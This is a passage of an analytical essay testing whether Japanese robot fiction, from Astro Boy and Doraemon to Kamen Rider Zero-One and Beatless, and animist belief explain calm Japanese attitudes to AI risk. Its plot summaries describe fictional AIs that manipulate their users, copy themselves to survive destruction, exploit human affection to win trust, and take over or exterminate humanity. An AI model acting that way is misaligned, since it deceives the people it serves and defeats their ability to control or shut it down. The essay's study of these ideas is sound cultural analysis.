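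The title character of "The Blue Knight", which ran from October 1965 to March 1966, is a robot in armour who wants to abolish the robot law and found a robot nation. He attacks mines where robots labour and plants that scrap old robots, and he doesn't care if people die. A nobleman called Count Burg finds that the Knight's sword gives some robots an electric shock but not others. He persuades the police to make every robot in the country hold a copy of it, and to scrap any that feel no shock, on the theory that they must be the same kind of robot as the Knight. When Astro's parents fail the test, Astro takes them from the police by force and joins the rebels in the mountains.

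The army attacks with tanks, missiles and an electromagnetic pulse, and loses. The Knight then decides to execute his prisoners. Astro fights him over it and is destroyed shielding the scientist who built the Knight from the Knight's spear. The reader learns only then that Burg had taken the Knight's robot sister as his bride, beaten her, and smashed her and her little brother to pieces. When Burg stabs the Knight in the back at the end, Professor Ochanomizu, the gentlest man in the series, hammers Burg into the ground with his enormous nose.

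Tezuka plainly sympathizes with the robots, though he doesn't condone killing prisoners. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", the machines revolt and wipe out humankind. The historian Yuki Tanaka argues in *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* (2010) that Tezuka clearly had the play in mind but never gave up hope that people would be wise enough to use science well. Tanaka also observes that when other robots rebel, Astro often can't decide which side is right.

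Tanaka treats Astro's death at the Knight's hands as the end of the series, but Tezuka revived him at once in an even less friendly sequel. After failing 23 times to repair Astro, the ministry has to call in Tenma, who wants Astro to conquer the world. Tenma revives him with an altered mind. Astro throws both scientists out of the laboratory, declares it a place for robots only, and wakes the largest of Tenma's machines to help him break into the ministry. Benzon's claim that no robot in the series comes close to threatening all of humanity is still roughly right, since Astro never gets to rule anything, but the hero comes closer than a reader of Benzon would expect.

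The Slings and Arrows reports that, in his introduction to the two stories, Tezuka said people pressed him in 1965 to make Astro angrier and less of a goody-goody, to match the mood of the times. He gave in reluctantly, and found that readers disliked the change as much as he did. This supports the friendly reading, because his audience preferred the nice Astro to one who turned on humans.

### How Tezuka wanted people to read it

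In *Save Our Mother Earth*, a book of essays published in 1989, shortly after his death, Tezuka complained that people thought *Astro Boy* depicted a future made prosperous and happy by technology. He said that was not his theme, and that he had also meant to show how science that advances without regard for nature or humanity divides societies, creates discrimination and harms living things.

He also worried specifically about computers. *Message for Earth*, another part of the official website, quotes a magazine essay in which he wrote that computers free people from production and intellectual work, or perhaps banish them from it, leaving them "mere slaves of computers". Robots, he thought, might then become the "people" of the future. Astro Boy's creator was warning that machines could displace humanity, though he didn't predict extinction.

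Tezuka was also willing to take credit for Japan's robots. Google Arts & Culture attributes to him the remark that the country's advanced robot technology, including robots that serve as friends of humans, might all be traced back to *Astro Boy*. Readers who remembered only his pride were not imagining it, though he could also have feared what later engineers would build.

Tezuka's children later had to respond to this possible misreading. Astro runs on nuclear power, and after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, online critics blamed him for making it look safe. Tezuka's daughter Rumiko replied that her father had shown that humans "aren't wise enough to make full use of science" (Takeda, 2013, *Tezuka's family blasts criticism on Astro Boy's nuclear influence*). The critics were making the same kind of argument as the friendly-robot explanation, that a lovable character made the public complacent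 about a dangerous technology. Rumiko's reply describes what Tezuka put into the stories, so it doesn't really answer a complaint about their effect on the public. Her brother seems to have recognised the difference. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Astro Boy as role model*, that after the war people took the series as a "dream future", though the stories often criticise authority and technology.

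Television may explain much of the difference. Yamamoto points out that the light-hearted Astro became widespread only with the animated series, which began in 1963, and that the 1950s comic included dark and tragic episodes.

At least one Japanese reader, Naoki Urasawa, remembered the darkness in *Astro Boy*. Between 2003 and 2009, he and the writer Takashi Nagasaki retold "The Greatest Robot on Earth" for adults as a murder mystery called *Pluto*. According to Popverse's *Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy is much darker and "deeper"*, Urasawa regards *Pluto* as faithful to undertones already in the original. Its main character is Gesicht, a robot detective with a wife, thinning hair and nightmares. The great robots had all served as weapons in a war in Central Asia. One of them, Hercules, says he learned the intent to kill when he saw mountains of robot corpses, and that he can no longer bring himself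 to destroy an opponent.

Baba, who wrote about *Pluto* while it was still running, took its robots to be "new humans", with feelings like ours and abilities far beyond ours. He thought people and machines were already moving towards a shared life. Yet he started from the premise that robots in novels, films and cartoons mostly rebel against humans, and he included *Pluto* in this. Proponents of the friendly-robot explanation usually attribute such rebellion to Western robots.

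### Doraemon's gadgets and two robot armies

Fujiko F. Fujio's *Doraemon* is a gentler work, and its usual plot has little to do with robots. Nobita is in trouble at school or with his friends and begs Doraemon for help. Doraemon takes a gadget from the pocket on his belly. The gadget works, but Nobita gets greedy or careless and ends up worse off than before. In one of the films, Nobita wants help with skiing, so Doraemon lends him a high-powered ski. Nobita sets off before Doraemon has finished explaining it and can't stop. The ski works as its makers intended, and the fault is Nobita's. A child who has seen a few hundred of these episodes may have learned that a powerful tool can do what you asked and still get you into trouble, but won't have learned to fear machines.

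Two of the first fourteen Doraemon films go much further. In *Nobita and the Steel Troops* (1986), the children find the parts of a giant robot and assemble it as a toy. They learn it is a weapon when their friend Shizuka accidentally fires its lasers and destroys a skyscraper in the uninhabited mirror world where they are playing. The robot comes from Mechatopia, a planet of machines. The robots there once enslaved one another, until a revolution freed them, and they now plan to enslave humanity instead.

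Shizuka nurses an injured android called Lilulu, who has tried to kill her. Lilulu eventually pleads with her commander to call off the invasion, but he sentences her to death. Kindness has won over one robot but not the army, which is about to defeat the children when Shizuka and Lilulu travel back in time to find the scientist who built the first two robots of Mechatopia. He agrees to reprogram them but is too frail to finish, so Lilulu completes the work. Correcting the design saves humanity by changing the robots' history, which makes the invaders vanish, and Lilulu with them.

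*Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth* (1993) is closer to present-day warnings about AI. The people of the planet Chamocha build tin robots to help them in daily life, and then a super-robot, Napogisutora, to develop better ones. A nobleman, Galion, notices that people are growing weak because they no longer use their bodies. Napogisutora's solution is a capsule that carries them around. Once everyone has one, Napogisutora rebels and takes them all prisoner. His soldiers also capture Doraemon, give him electric shocks until he stops working, and dump him in the sea as scrap.

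The children win with a computer virus that Galion had hidden on a disc in case the robots ever rose up, and the people of Chamocha promise not to rely so heavily on robots again. This film for primary-school children already contains several parts of the case for worrying about AI catastrophe: a machine whose job is to improve machines, a population that hands over more and more because each step is convenient, and a takeover that comes when people are too feeble to resist. The disc makes the story comforting, but researchers who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone will have a comparable safeguard.

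*Steel Troops* earned about 20 million dollars at the box office, *Tin Labyrinth* about 26 million, and a 2011 remake of *Steel Troops* about 32 million. Millions of Japanese adults must have seen a Doraemon film in which a robot army attacks the Earth.

### The best case for the friendly reading

A defender of the friendly-robot explanation can accept all of this and reply that people remember characters better than plots. The characters have reached a very large audience. The collected volumes of *Astro Boy* have sold over 100 million copies worldwide. The first television series ran for 193 episodes, and at its peak, 40 per cent of Japanese people with access to a television watched it. Few of those viewers could now explain what the Blue Knight wanted, but nearly all would recognise Astro and say he was good.

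Japanese officials have treated both robots as national assets. The foreign ministry made Astro its envoy for safe overseas travel in 2007 and Doraemon its "anime ambassador" a year later. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, cite Astro's appointment and his registration as a citizen as signs of a "very different stance on robots" in Japan. Such honours show that the characters are popular and that officials consider them respectable, but they are weaker evidence of attitudes to machines. Americans, for example, are still afraid of bears, although the US Forest Service has used a cartoon bear in its campaigns against forest fires since the 1940s.

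Engineers' testimony is better evidence because it connects the stories to something people did. Takanori Shibata, for example, remarked that Mighty Atom taught the Japanese to expect help from humanoid robots. Masato Hirose, who led work on Honda's walking robots, recalled that when he joined the project in the 1980s, his superiors told him to build something like Astro Boy. Masahiko Osawa, an AI researcher at Nihon University, published a book in 2020 about his serious plan to build Doraemon. The two characters evidently made some gifted people want to make robots and gave their managers a way to describe the goal. But this evidence is selective, because journalists seek out roboticists who loved Astro Boy, not fans who went into other professions. People can also want to build a machine and still fear it, as the AI company leaders who signed the extinction statement show.

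The Los Angeles Times article contains a stronger argument, that Astro's popularity now depends more on merchandise than on stories. People who buy the merchandise may never have read the comic or watched the cartoon. Schodt, who translated the comic into English, told the newspaper that Astro's popularity rests on the appeal of the character. If so, counting dark episodes doesn't show how Astro influences people. Someone who knows him only from a keyring has seen a smiling robot child, but not the robot laws, the scrapyard or the sword test. The friendly reading would then survive Tezuka's objections, but it would be weaker, because a keyring gives its owner no idea what a machine would do if it were cleverer than people and wanted something different.

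### What a child could learn about AI

The explanation depends on children learning from these stories that machines are kind, but that is the hardest lesson to draw from the plots. Astro spends much of his time fighting other robots. A child would have to generalise from him and ignore his enemies, though children may well do that.

It is much easier to conclude that machines deserve rights. The Blue Knight story makes little sense otherwise, and in a scene that *About Tezuka Osamu* singles out, children stand in front of Astro as a human shield. This lesson could affect how people hear warnings about superintelligence, even though it doesn't make robots seem harmless. In "The Blue Knight" robots revolt because people have enslaved, scrapped and beaten them, so people can prevent a revolt by treating robots decently. In the usual argument for AI doom, a superintelligence with no grievance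 might destroy humanity in pursuit of some unrelated goal, however well people treated it. Someone who learned about robot revolts from Tezuka may find this argument strange or assume that good treatment would prevent the catastrophe.

The moral of *Tin Labyrinth*, made explicit in its last scene, is that relying on machines is dangerous. If Japanese children absorbed that lesson, it should make them more receptive to warnings about AI. But it may be hard to absorb from a series in which Nobita relies on Doraemon every week and nobody suggests sending the robot back.

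Nearly all of these stories fit the lesson that a single loyal robot is safe and will protect people from other robots. Astro stops Frankenstein and stands up to the Blue Knight, and Doraemon helps to defeat both robot armies. People trust Astro and Doraemon because they know them. Astro has parents and a place at school, and Doraemon lives in Nobita's house. Tenma's repair of Astro is the exception because it shows that anyone with access to a loyal robot's mind can change his loyalties, but readers rejected that version of Astro.

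A person who had learned this would expect some machines to be dangerous and would count on having a good one on their side. That would fit the mixture of calm and concern in the Japanese polls, although plenty of people who never watched *Doraemon* feel the same way.

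## Japanese fiction about machines that rebel or rule

Dangerous machines are common in Japanese fiction, including morning television for small children. The friendly-robot explanation holds only if friendly machines outnumber dangerous ones by a wider margin than in American fiction, but nobody seems to have published a count that could settle this.

Japan's popular friendly robots go beyond Astro Boy and Doraemon. Arale, the robot girl in Akira Toriyama's comic *Dr. Slump* (1980–84), was a national craze, even though she can split the planet with a punch. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarizing Danit Gal's case for Japan as a country of human–robot partnership, names the screen romances with machines *Absolute Boyfriend* and *Cyborg She*, both from 2008, and the later television drama *Ando Lloyd*. In *Ando Lloyd*, the android hero protects a woman from killers sent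 from the future, roughly the plot of *Terminator 2*.

Many of the most famous Japanese robots have no minds, so they are neither friends nor enemies. The giant robot in Mitsuteru Yokoyama's *Tetsujin 28* (1956–66) obeys whoever holds the remote control. The robots in *Gundam*, which began in 1979, are weapons with a pilot inside. Bandai Namco (2021), the toy and games company, reported *Gundam* sales of 95.0 billion yen for its 2021 financial year, up from 78.1 billion the year before. Given these sales, Japanese audiences clearly enjoy robots, but the robots in *Gundam* are closer to fighter planes than to Doraemon.

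### Computers that people put in charge

Osamu Tezuka, the creator of Astro Boy, also wrote one of the bleakest Japanese stories about computers. *Future*, part of his long series *Phoenix*, ran in 1967 and 1968, while *Astro Boy* was still appearing. It takes place in 3404, when the Earth's surface is dying and the remaining humans live in five underground cities. A computer governs each city, and people have stopped questioning its decisions.

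Masato, a young official in the city of Yamato, lives with Tamami, a shape-shifting alien whose kind the authorities want dead. He refuses to kill her, and they escape to the surface. Their flight starts a dispute between Yamato and a rival city, Lengud, which the two cities' computers argue directly. Each has calculated that it is right, so both conclude that the cities must fight, and the officials obey. Nuclear explosions destroy all five cities, including the three uninvolved in the dispute. A few people survive in a scientist's dome, but only Masato lives on, because the phoenix of the title has made him immortal. He waits alone for life to evolve again.

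The catastrophe happens because people let these computers make the final decisions and two of the computers disagreed, not because the computers hate people or have seized power. This differs from the usual AI doom story but, like *Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth*, it shows the danger of leaving too much to machines. Tezuka also included a clumsy, gentle household robot in *Future* called Robita, which has a face, unlike the computers that end civilisation.

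Shinichi Hoshi, famous for his very short stories, imagined a more comfortable form of control than a robot uprising in *Koe no ami* ("Voice Net", 1970). Its linked stories take place in an apartment building whose telephones give advice, diagnose illnesses and store private information. The computers behind the telephones begin to act together and use the information they hold about people to keep them in line. Most residents would find it hard to explain what they had lost. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) observe in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that Hoshi's network recommends things and runs on ratings, much as the internet does now.

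Keiko Takemiya's comic *Toward the Terra* (1977–80) is harsher. Humans have ruined the Earth and let computers manage society. The computers assign children to foster parents, erase their childhood memories at fourteen and hunt down telepaths called the Mu. The comic won the Seiun Award, a leading Japanese prize for science fiction, and became a film in 1980 and a television series in 2007.

*Psycho-Pass*, a television series that began in 2012, applies the same idea to policing. The Sibyl System scans people's minds and gives each person a number for how likely they are to commit a crime. Police carry guns that fire only if the system approves, and people with a high enough score can be killed before they have done anything. The heroine, a police inspector, discovers that Sibyl is a network of human brains, many of them taken from criminals whom the scanners couldn't read. She lets it keep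 running because she thinks society would collapse without it.

### Revolt and extermination

In other Japanese stories, machines turn on people. In *Casshan*, a television cartoon from 1973 and 1974, lightning brings a robot to life, and he raises a robot army to conquer humanity. His inventor's son becomes an android to fight them. Tsutomu Nihei's comic *Blame!* (1997–2003), which Netflix released as a film in 2017, begins long after an infection destroyed the gene that let people control a gigantic city. Automatic builders keep extending the city, and nobody can stop them. Its security system treats anyone without the gene as an intruder and kills them.

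The heroine of *Vivy: Fluorite Eye's Song* (2021) is an AI singer at a theme park. A program arrives from a hundred years in the future, where AIs are massacring humans, and recruits her to change history. She spends the century preventing one incident after another, but the massacre happens anyway. The AI network responsible, the Archive, has concluded that humans depend so heavily on AI that they have stopped developing, and that AIs should replace them. Vivy stops the killing with a song that shuts down every AI, including herself.

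The film *AI Amok* (2020) stays closer to real technology. In 2030 a medical AI called Nozomi manages health care across Japan, until it starts sorting people into those who deserve to live and those who don't. The police suspect its designer, who goes on the run, but the culprit turns out to be a police official.

The most useful example is *Kamen Rider Zero-One*, because it was made for children and its theme is the singularity. The series, part of the long-running *Kamen Rider* franchise about masked heroes, ran for 45 episodes on TV Asahi from September 2019 to August 2020. Takahito Omori, one of its producers, visited technology institutes and talked to AI experts while developing it.

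Aruto, a failed comedian, inherits Hiden Intelligence, which makes humanlike androids called Humagears. They work as sushi chefs, bus guides, nurses and teachers. Sometimes one develops a self, which the characters call reaching "singularity". One Humagear, a high school basketball coach, comes close by caring too much about his team, and the staff want to reboot him before he causes trouble. The word here means roughly that a robot has acquired a heart, and has little to do with self-improving machines. A child who learned the word from this story might well find later talk of a singularity appealing.

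But a terrorist group hacks Humagears that have reached singularity and turns them into monsters. According to the fan-run Kamen Rider Wiki, the group originally aimed to wipe out humanity in obedience to an AI called the Ark. Engineers from eleven technology companies had built the Ark to run on a satellite. Gai Amatsu, the head of a rival company, fed it data about human malice, and it concluded that it had to exterminate humanity to save every other species.

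Aruto's father figure, a Humagear, sabotaged the satellite's launch, and it sank in the ruins of a town. The Ark stayed active and, over the following years, manipulated both Amatsu and the terrorists into reviving it. By the last third of the series, it can take over a Humagear's body. In the episode 36 entry of The Tokusatsu Network's preview series *Next Time on Kamen Rider Zero-One* (2020), the Ark asks how to destroy humanity. It easily defeats Aruto, who begins to fear that AI may be evolving beyond human understanding. When he finally beats it, he learns that it has copied itself to another satellite and can return as often as it likes.

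A seven-year-old could therefore have learned from a Sunday-morning programme that an AI can acquire terrible aims from its data, manipulate people who think they are using it, and survive destruction by keeping copies. These ideas all appear in serious discussions of AI catastrophe. But the series makes the danger easier to face by giving the Ark a body that a hero can fight.

### Machines that people can't follow

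In Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless* (2012), which became a television series in 2018, the most capable machine does not want to harm anyone. The story is set in the early twenty-second century. Computers overtook human intelligence decades earlier and now design devices that no human understands. Malfunctioning robots attack Arato, a schoolboy, and an android called Lacia saves him after he agrees to become her legal owner, which makes him responsible for whatever she does.

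Lacia looks like a beautiful girl. She tells Arato that she has no soul, but he falls in love with her anyway. Hase uses the term "analog hacking" for the way a machine with a human shape can exploit people's automatic responses to faces, voices and gender, much as a hacker exploits a flaw in software. Lacia does this to crowds as well as to Arato. Her body is only the visible part of a far more powerful computer system, and Arato can't check her reasons for what she asks him to do. He decides to trust her, even though he knows she may have calculated every smile to win his trust.

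*Beatless* treats affection for a robot with a face as a weakness that a superintelligence could exploit, so it could almost be a reply to the friendly-robot explanation. Osawa and colleagues call it a key story for people designing future AI. Hase, who wrote *Beatless*, is also a co-author of the paper, so this praise isn't independent. But he has served on the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, so at least some Japanese AI researchers have worked with someone who writes about this danger.

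The title character of Chōhei Kambayashi's *Yukikaze* (1984) is the computer of a combat aircraft in a war against aliens. The pilot trusts the aircraft more than he trusts people, but the computer's goal is to win, and he comes to suspect that the war is really between the aliens and the machines, and that humans are an obstacle. At the end of the book, Yukikaze ejects him, moves its data to a newer aircraft and destroys the old one.

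### Did anyone watch them?

These counterexamples matter because some reached beyond enthusiasts. Tezuka and Hoshi were among the most widely read Japanese authors of their time. *Kamen Rider* is a major commercial franchise, and Bandai Namco lists its sales separately in the same short table as *Dragon Ball*, *Gundam* and *One Piece*. Other examples were less popular. *Blame!* and *Yukikaze* may be niche tastes, and *Koe no ami* probably had a much smaller audience than Doraemon.

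A December 2019 film with the casts of *Zero-One* and the previous *Kamen Rider* series earned about 7.5 million dollars. In its plot, someone changes history so that a Humagear has killed the company's founder and taken over the world. A second film earned about 2.6 million dollars in December 2020, during the pandemic. Even the first film earned only about a third as much as either of the two Doraemon films with robot armies did on original release. But most people who knew the series would have watched it on television, so ticket sales understate its audience.

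Japanese audiences also watched American films about killer machines, and *Terminator 2* and the *Matrix* films were major hits in Japanese cinemas. Osawa and colleagues note that American science fiction has a strong influence in every country, including Japan. If childhood fiction determines how people feel about AI, the relevant fiction is whatever children watched, including imports. The friendly-robot explanation usually compares what each country produced, which makes Japanese and American audiences look more different than they were.

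### Choosing the pair chooses the answer

Comparisons between Japan and the West often rest on two works. Hagerty and Rubinov compare the *Terminator* films, which scholars have linked to American fears of killer robots, with Mighty Atom, though they qualify their claim about Japan. Barthelmess and Furbach start with the common science-fiction plot in which robots go mad and threaten humanity, then discuss Astro Boy's official honours in Japan. Someone could support the opposite conclusion, that American fiction trusts robots and Japanese fiction is terrified of them, by comparing R2-D2, the brave robot in *Star Wars*, with the computers in *Phoenix*.

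Even a randomly drawn pair of one Japanese and one American machine would be weak evidence of a difference between the two countries' fiction. If 60 per cent of the machines in Japanese fiction and 40 per cent of those in American fiction are friendly, the chance of drawing a friendly Japanese machine and an unfriendly American one is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. If half the machines in both countries are friendly, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Drawing such a pair would therefore favour the first hypothesis by only 36 to 25. A pair that somebody picked to illustrate a point is even weaker evidence, because both countries have produced enough robots of each kind that anyone looking for such a pair could find one.

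The same objection applies to the stories described here. They prove that Japanese fiction has a substantial tradition of dangerous machines, but they can't show that such machines are as common as friendly ones, because the stories were easy to find by looking for dangerous machines.

### How to count them fairly

For a fair count, researchers could take the most-watched films and television series and the best-selling comics and novels in Japan and the United States for each decade, including imports, and keep every work in which a machine with a mind matters to the plot. They would then summarise each story, leaving out names, places and anything else that reveals the country. Coders who knew neither the country nor the hypothesis would record whether each machine helps people, harms them, rules them or does some of each. Around 95 machines per country should give a good chance of detecting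 a difference as large as 60 per cent friendly in one country and 40 per cent in the other.

The researchers would also have to decide how much weight to give Doraemon. Counting each character once would give him the same weight as a villain from a forgotten cartoon. If characters were instead weighted by the hours people have spent watching them, Doraemon might outweigh all the dangerous machines in this section combined. Weighting by viewing time better suits the friendly-robot explanation, which is about what children absorbed. It would probably also strengthen the case for that explanation, though it would give great weight to R2-D2, a friendly robot from American film, as well.

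Osawa and colleagues have come closest to such a count. They worked with seven experts from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, six critics and a novelist, to assemble 115 fictional AIs dating from 1912 to 2019. Of these, 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States. Two experts scored features such as consciousness, network connection and friendliness to humans on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two people achieve:

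κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers then let a clustering program sort the machines into four groups.

| Type of fictional AI | Examples | Number | Average friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Astro Boy, the robots of *I, Robot* | 46 | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure | Skynet, Lacia | 25 | 0.82 |
| Machine | the forecasting computer in *Inter Ice Age 4* | 18 | 0.58 |
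| Buddy | HAL 9000, Yukikaze | 26 | 0.56 |

The average friendliness score, weighted by group size, is about 0.73, so the machines in this mostly Japanese and American sample are friendly on the whole. Infrastructure AIs, the networked systems that most resemble a superintelligence in a data centre, score nearly as high as humanlike robots, even though they include Skynet, which starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The differences in friendliness between the four types weren't statistically significant.

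Osawa and colleagues didn't report friendliness by country, which is the comparison needed to test the friendly-robot explanation. The published averages imply that even if every Japanese machine had scored a perfect 1, the American average would still be above 0.4, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers offer their data on request, so someone could make the comparison quickly. With samples of this size and scores this spread out, the gap between the two countries would have to be about 0.13 to stand out clearly from chance.

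The comparison still wouldn't show which kinds of machine are most common, because the experts chose them to make a diverse list of influential or unusual AIs. When several were similar, they kept the original, and when one work contained several, they kept the most distinctive. If fifty Japanese cartoons had copied Astro Boy, the list would include only Astro Boy. This is a sensible way to map the range of ideas in science fiction, but it hides how common each idea is. The list also leans heavily towards books, with 93 machines from novels, 12 from comics and 7 from films. Osawa and colleagues say that the selection favours Japanese and American works and may reflect a Japanese cultural background.

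Some classifications of individual machines are also surprising. In Kōbō Abe's novel *Inter Ice Age 4* (1959), a scientist's forecasting computer simulates his mind, and the simulation arranges his death because he would never accept the future it has predicted. The computer nevertheless falls in a group of machines Osawa and colleagues describe as less intelligent than humans. HAL 9000, who kills most of his crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, counts as a "buddy" because he works alongside people. These labels aren't absurd, but a reader couldn't tell from them how frightening the machines are.

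The sample does suggest that the typical fictional AI has changed. Of the 74 machines from 1946 to 1995, 32 were of the human type and 14 were infrastructure. Of the 29 from 1996 to 2019, 7 were of the human type and 11 were infrastructure. If that reflects fiction more generally, younger audiences have met fewer robots like Astro Boy and more systems like Skynet or Lacia.

Mubin, Wadibhasme and Jordan's *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) examined 121 mentions of fictional robots in computing papers and found that most were neutral or utopian. Computing researchers seem to cite friendlier robots than are typical of fiction as a whole. A Japanese engineer who mentions Astro Boy may therefore be doing what computing researchers generally do, rather than expressing a peculiarly Japanese view of robots.

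Few researchers who study attitudes to AI have analysed fiction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and concluded that cultural narratives help to shape how the public sees AI. Surveys made up nearly 60 per cent of the studies, and analyses of news media 3.2 per cent. The review's breakdown of methods has no category for analyses of novels, films or comics.

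### Do the dark stories blame people?

Defenders of the friendly-robot explanation can accept that Japanese fiction contains many dangerous machines but argue that it treats them differently. On this view, even in the dark stories, people are to blame for what the machines do, as in "The Blue Knight," or humans and machines make peace in the end.

*Ghost in the Shell*, Mamoru Oshii's 1995 film of a comic by Masamune Shirow, is a good example for those who defend the friendly-robot explanation. A program created for government espionage becomes conscious, escapes and asks the heroine, a cyborg police officer, to merge with it. She agrees. *The Matrix* borrowed much of its style from this film, but its machines keep humans in pods as a source of energy.

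*Kamen Rider Zero-One* fits the argument too. The Ark turns against humanity because Amatsu filled it with malice. The Tokusatsu Network's preview of episode 41 describes Aruto as seeking coexistence even with the robot terrorists. One of them, Horobi, later destroys Aruto's android secretary, and Aruto, overcome by rage, takes up the Ark's power to get revenge. Aruto and Horobi finally reconcile, and the terrorists become guardians who watch for human malice in case it produces another Ark. But nobody reconciles with the Ark itself, and its enemies destroy it, as they would in an American film.

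The other stories fit less consistently.

| Work | Who or what is at fault | What becomes of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| *Phoenix: Future* | People who let computers decide everything | Perishes with the cities |
| *Koe no ami* | Nobody in particular | Stays in control |
| *Toward the Terra* | People who handed over government | Destroyed |
| *Psycho-Pass* | The human minds inside the system | Stays in control |
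| *Casshan* | A lightning strike | Defeated |
| *Blame!* | An infection | Goes on killing |
| *Vivy* | An AI that thinks humans have stagnated | Shut down |
| *AI Amok* | A police official | Stopped |
| *Kamen Rider Zero-One* | A businessman | Ark destroyed, rebel robots reconciled |
| *Beatless* | Nobody in particular | The hero trusts her |

People are clearly at fault in five of the ten stories, and only *Zero-One* and *Beatless* end in anything like reconciliation. The heroine's bargain with Sibyl in *Psycho-Pass* might count as a third, though she is more resigned than reconciled. The defenders are half right about blame and mostly wrong about reconciliation, at least for stories anyone would pick as examples of danger. A sample that included gentler stories would support them more.

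American stories also blame people. In the *Terminator* films, the US military gives Skynet control of its weapons, and Skynet attacks when its operators panic and try to switch it off. HAL 9000 breaks down because his orders conflict. The hero of *Terminator 2* is a killer robot that humans have reprogrammed to protect a boy, and the original *Matrix* trilogy ends with a truce between humans and machines. A fair count should therefore record whom each story blames and how it ends. If Japanese stories reconcile humans and machines much more often than American ones, the defenders will have found a real difference, even if menacing machines are equally common in both countries' stories.

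That difference is most likely to appear in stories for children. *Zero-One* ends in peace with the rebel robots, and in *Nobita and the Steel Troops* kindness wins over an android who came to enslave humanity. Children's stories also reach large audiences at the age when, according to the friendly-robot explanation, attitudes form. But American children have *The Iron Giant* (1999), in which a boy befriends a robot built as a weapon, and *WALL-E* (2008), in which a lovable robot helps free humans from another robot that has taken control of their ship.

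## Animism as a reason for trusting machines

Defenders of the friendly-robot explanation can still appeal to religion, even if American children had friendly robots too. They argue that Shinto and Japanese Buddhism make a machine with a mind seem natural, so people accept it as a companion. There is some evidence that these religions make such a machine seem natural. The claim that people therefore accept it as a companion is much weaker, because Japanese tradition has many spirits that nobody would want as companions.

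### How a robot gets a spirit

Naho Kitano gives one of the fullest versions of this argument in *'Rinri'* (2006). She starts from the old belief that the sun, the moon, mountains and trees each have a spirit. People later came to believe that the things they made had spirits too. In pre-modern Japan, they often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, when its spirit was thought to come into being. On this view, the spirit is tied to the owner, so a robot that has served one person for years is likely to seem to have one.

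Kitano explains that the Japanese word for ethics, *rinri*, is written with two characters that together mean roughly the reasonable way to keep human relationships in harmony. In this view, everyone has a place among other people and should act accordingly. A robot can also have a place, through its owner, and should respect the owner and behave well if the owner treats it properly. Kitano had worked on a few government robot projects and rarely had occasion to discuss ethics there. She didn't see this as a bad sign, because she thought that expecting robots to be safe, useful and sometimes cute made people more eager to improve them.

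Kitano's theory comes close to an animist reason for not worrying about machines, but it covers only possessions. She warns against confusing an object's spirit with the independent minds of robots in Western science fiction, and she thinks a robot has its identity only while its owner is using it. Her theory gives no reason to expect good behaviour from an AI that has escaped its owner's control.

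Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist, reasoned from Buddhism instead. He is best known for the "uncanny valley", the dip in people's liking for a robot when it looks almost but not quite human. In *The Buddha in the Robot*, published in English in 1981, he argued that robots have Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment, just as people do, and that people shouldn't think of themselves as the masters of machines. This gives a robot dignity but doesn't guarantee it a good character, since murderers would have Buddha-nature too.

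The idea that spirits have moved into modern machines goes back at least to 1973. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), traces it to a speech that the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave at an industrial design congress in Kyoto. Umesao said that as nature disappeared, the gods were moving into buildings, machines and tools. He pointed out that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and left rice cakes for their telephones and televisions. The earliest use of "techno-animism" that Kureha found is in a 1983 essay by Takuji Okuno, who thought that young East Asians were as friendly with cars and computers as their ancestors had been with plants and insects.

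The American anthropologist Anne Allison made the term known abroad in *Millennial Monsters* (2006), a book about Japanese toys and characters. She wrote of an "animist unconscious" that lets spirits, robots and animals share a world in Japanese popular culture. But religion is only part of her account, in which companies also make their products seem alive by selling characters that people become attached to. Her theory explains why people buy Pokémon better than it explains why they would trust a machine.

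In their 2013 paper on techno-animism, Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok wanted instead to use Shinto to rethink how people relate to everything that isn't human. They wrote about "cosmograms", material things that show how a society pictures the universe, to avoid making claims about what Japanese people believe. That may be a sensible way to study a shrine or a robot, but it is less useful for explaining muted concern, which requires a claim about what people think, or at least about what they do.

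### Rites for dolls, cars and robot dogs

Much of the evidence for techno-animism consists of rituals. Japanese temples hold memorial services for dolls and worn-out sewing needles. Kitano reports that people take broken tools to a temple or shrine for burning instead of throwing them away, and that some take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray for safety from accidents. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for safety and for the success of the robot industry. The rites for Aibo robot dogs that Gal cited are similar.

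These customs suggest that many people feel they owe something to objects that have served them, but they are poor evidence that people trust machines. A driver who prays to avoid accidents presumably thinks cars are dangerous, and Tmsuk's prayer suggests that somebody there could imagine something going wrong.

Rituals also don't show what their participants believe. An American shipbuilder can break a bottle of champagne over a ship's bow without thinking that the ship has a spirit. The anthropologist Fabio Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, collects several Japanese examples that look less animist on inspection. They include the ceremonies for new robots that Benzon cited, which were common in factories in the early 1980s. Robert Geraci, a scholar who believes that Shinto helps the Japanese enjoy robots, acknowledged that the factories dropped the ceremonies as the number of robots grew and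 the novelty wore off. If people had thought that every robot had a spirit, the later robots would have needed ceremonies too.

Jensen and Blok's examples have similar problems. Their account of Shinto includes a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama, but the robot was a Buddhist monk. A journalist who interviewed its designer and the chapel's curator heard a more practical justification, that the robot "never forgets an anniversary" and its services are free. The memorial services that Japanese laboratories hold for their monkeys are also clearly Buddhist in form. Japanese religion often mixes the two traditions, but the distinction matters if Shinto in particular is supposed to explain people's attitudes.

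### An ancient belief or a recent story

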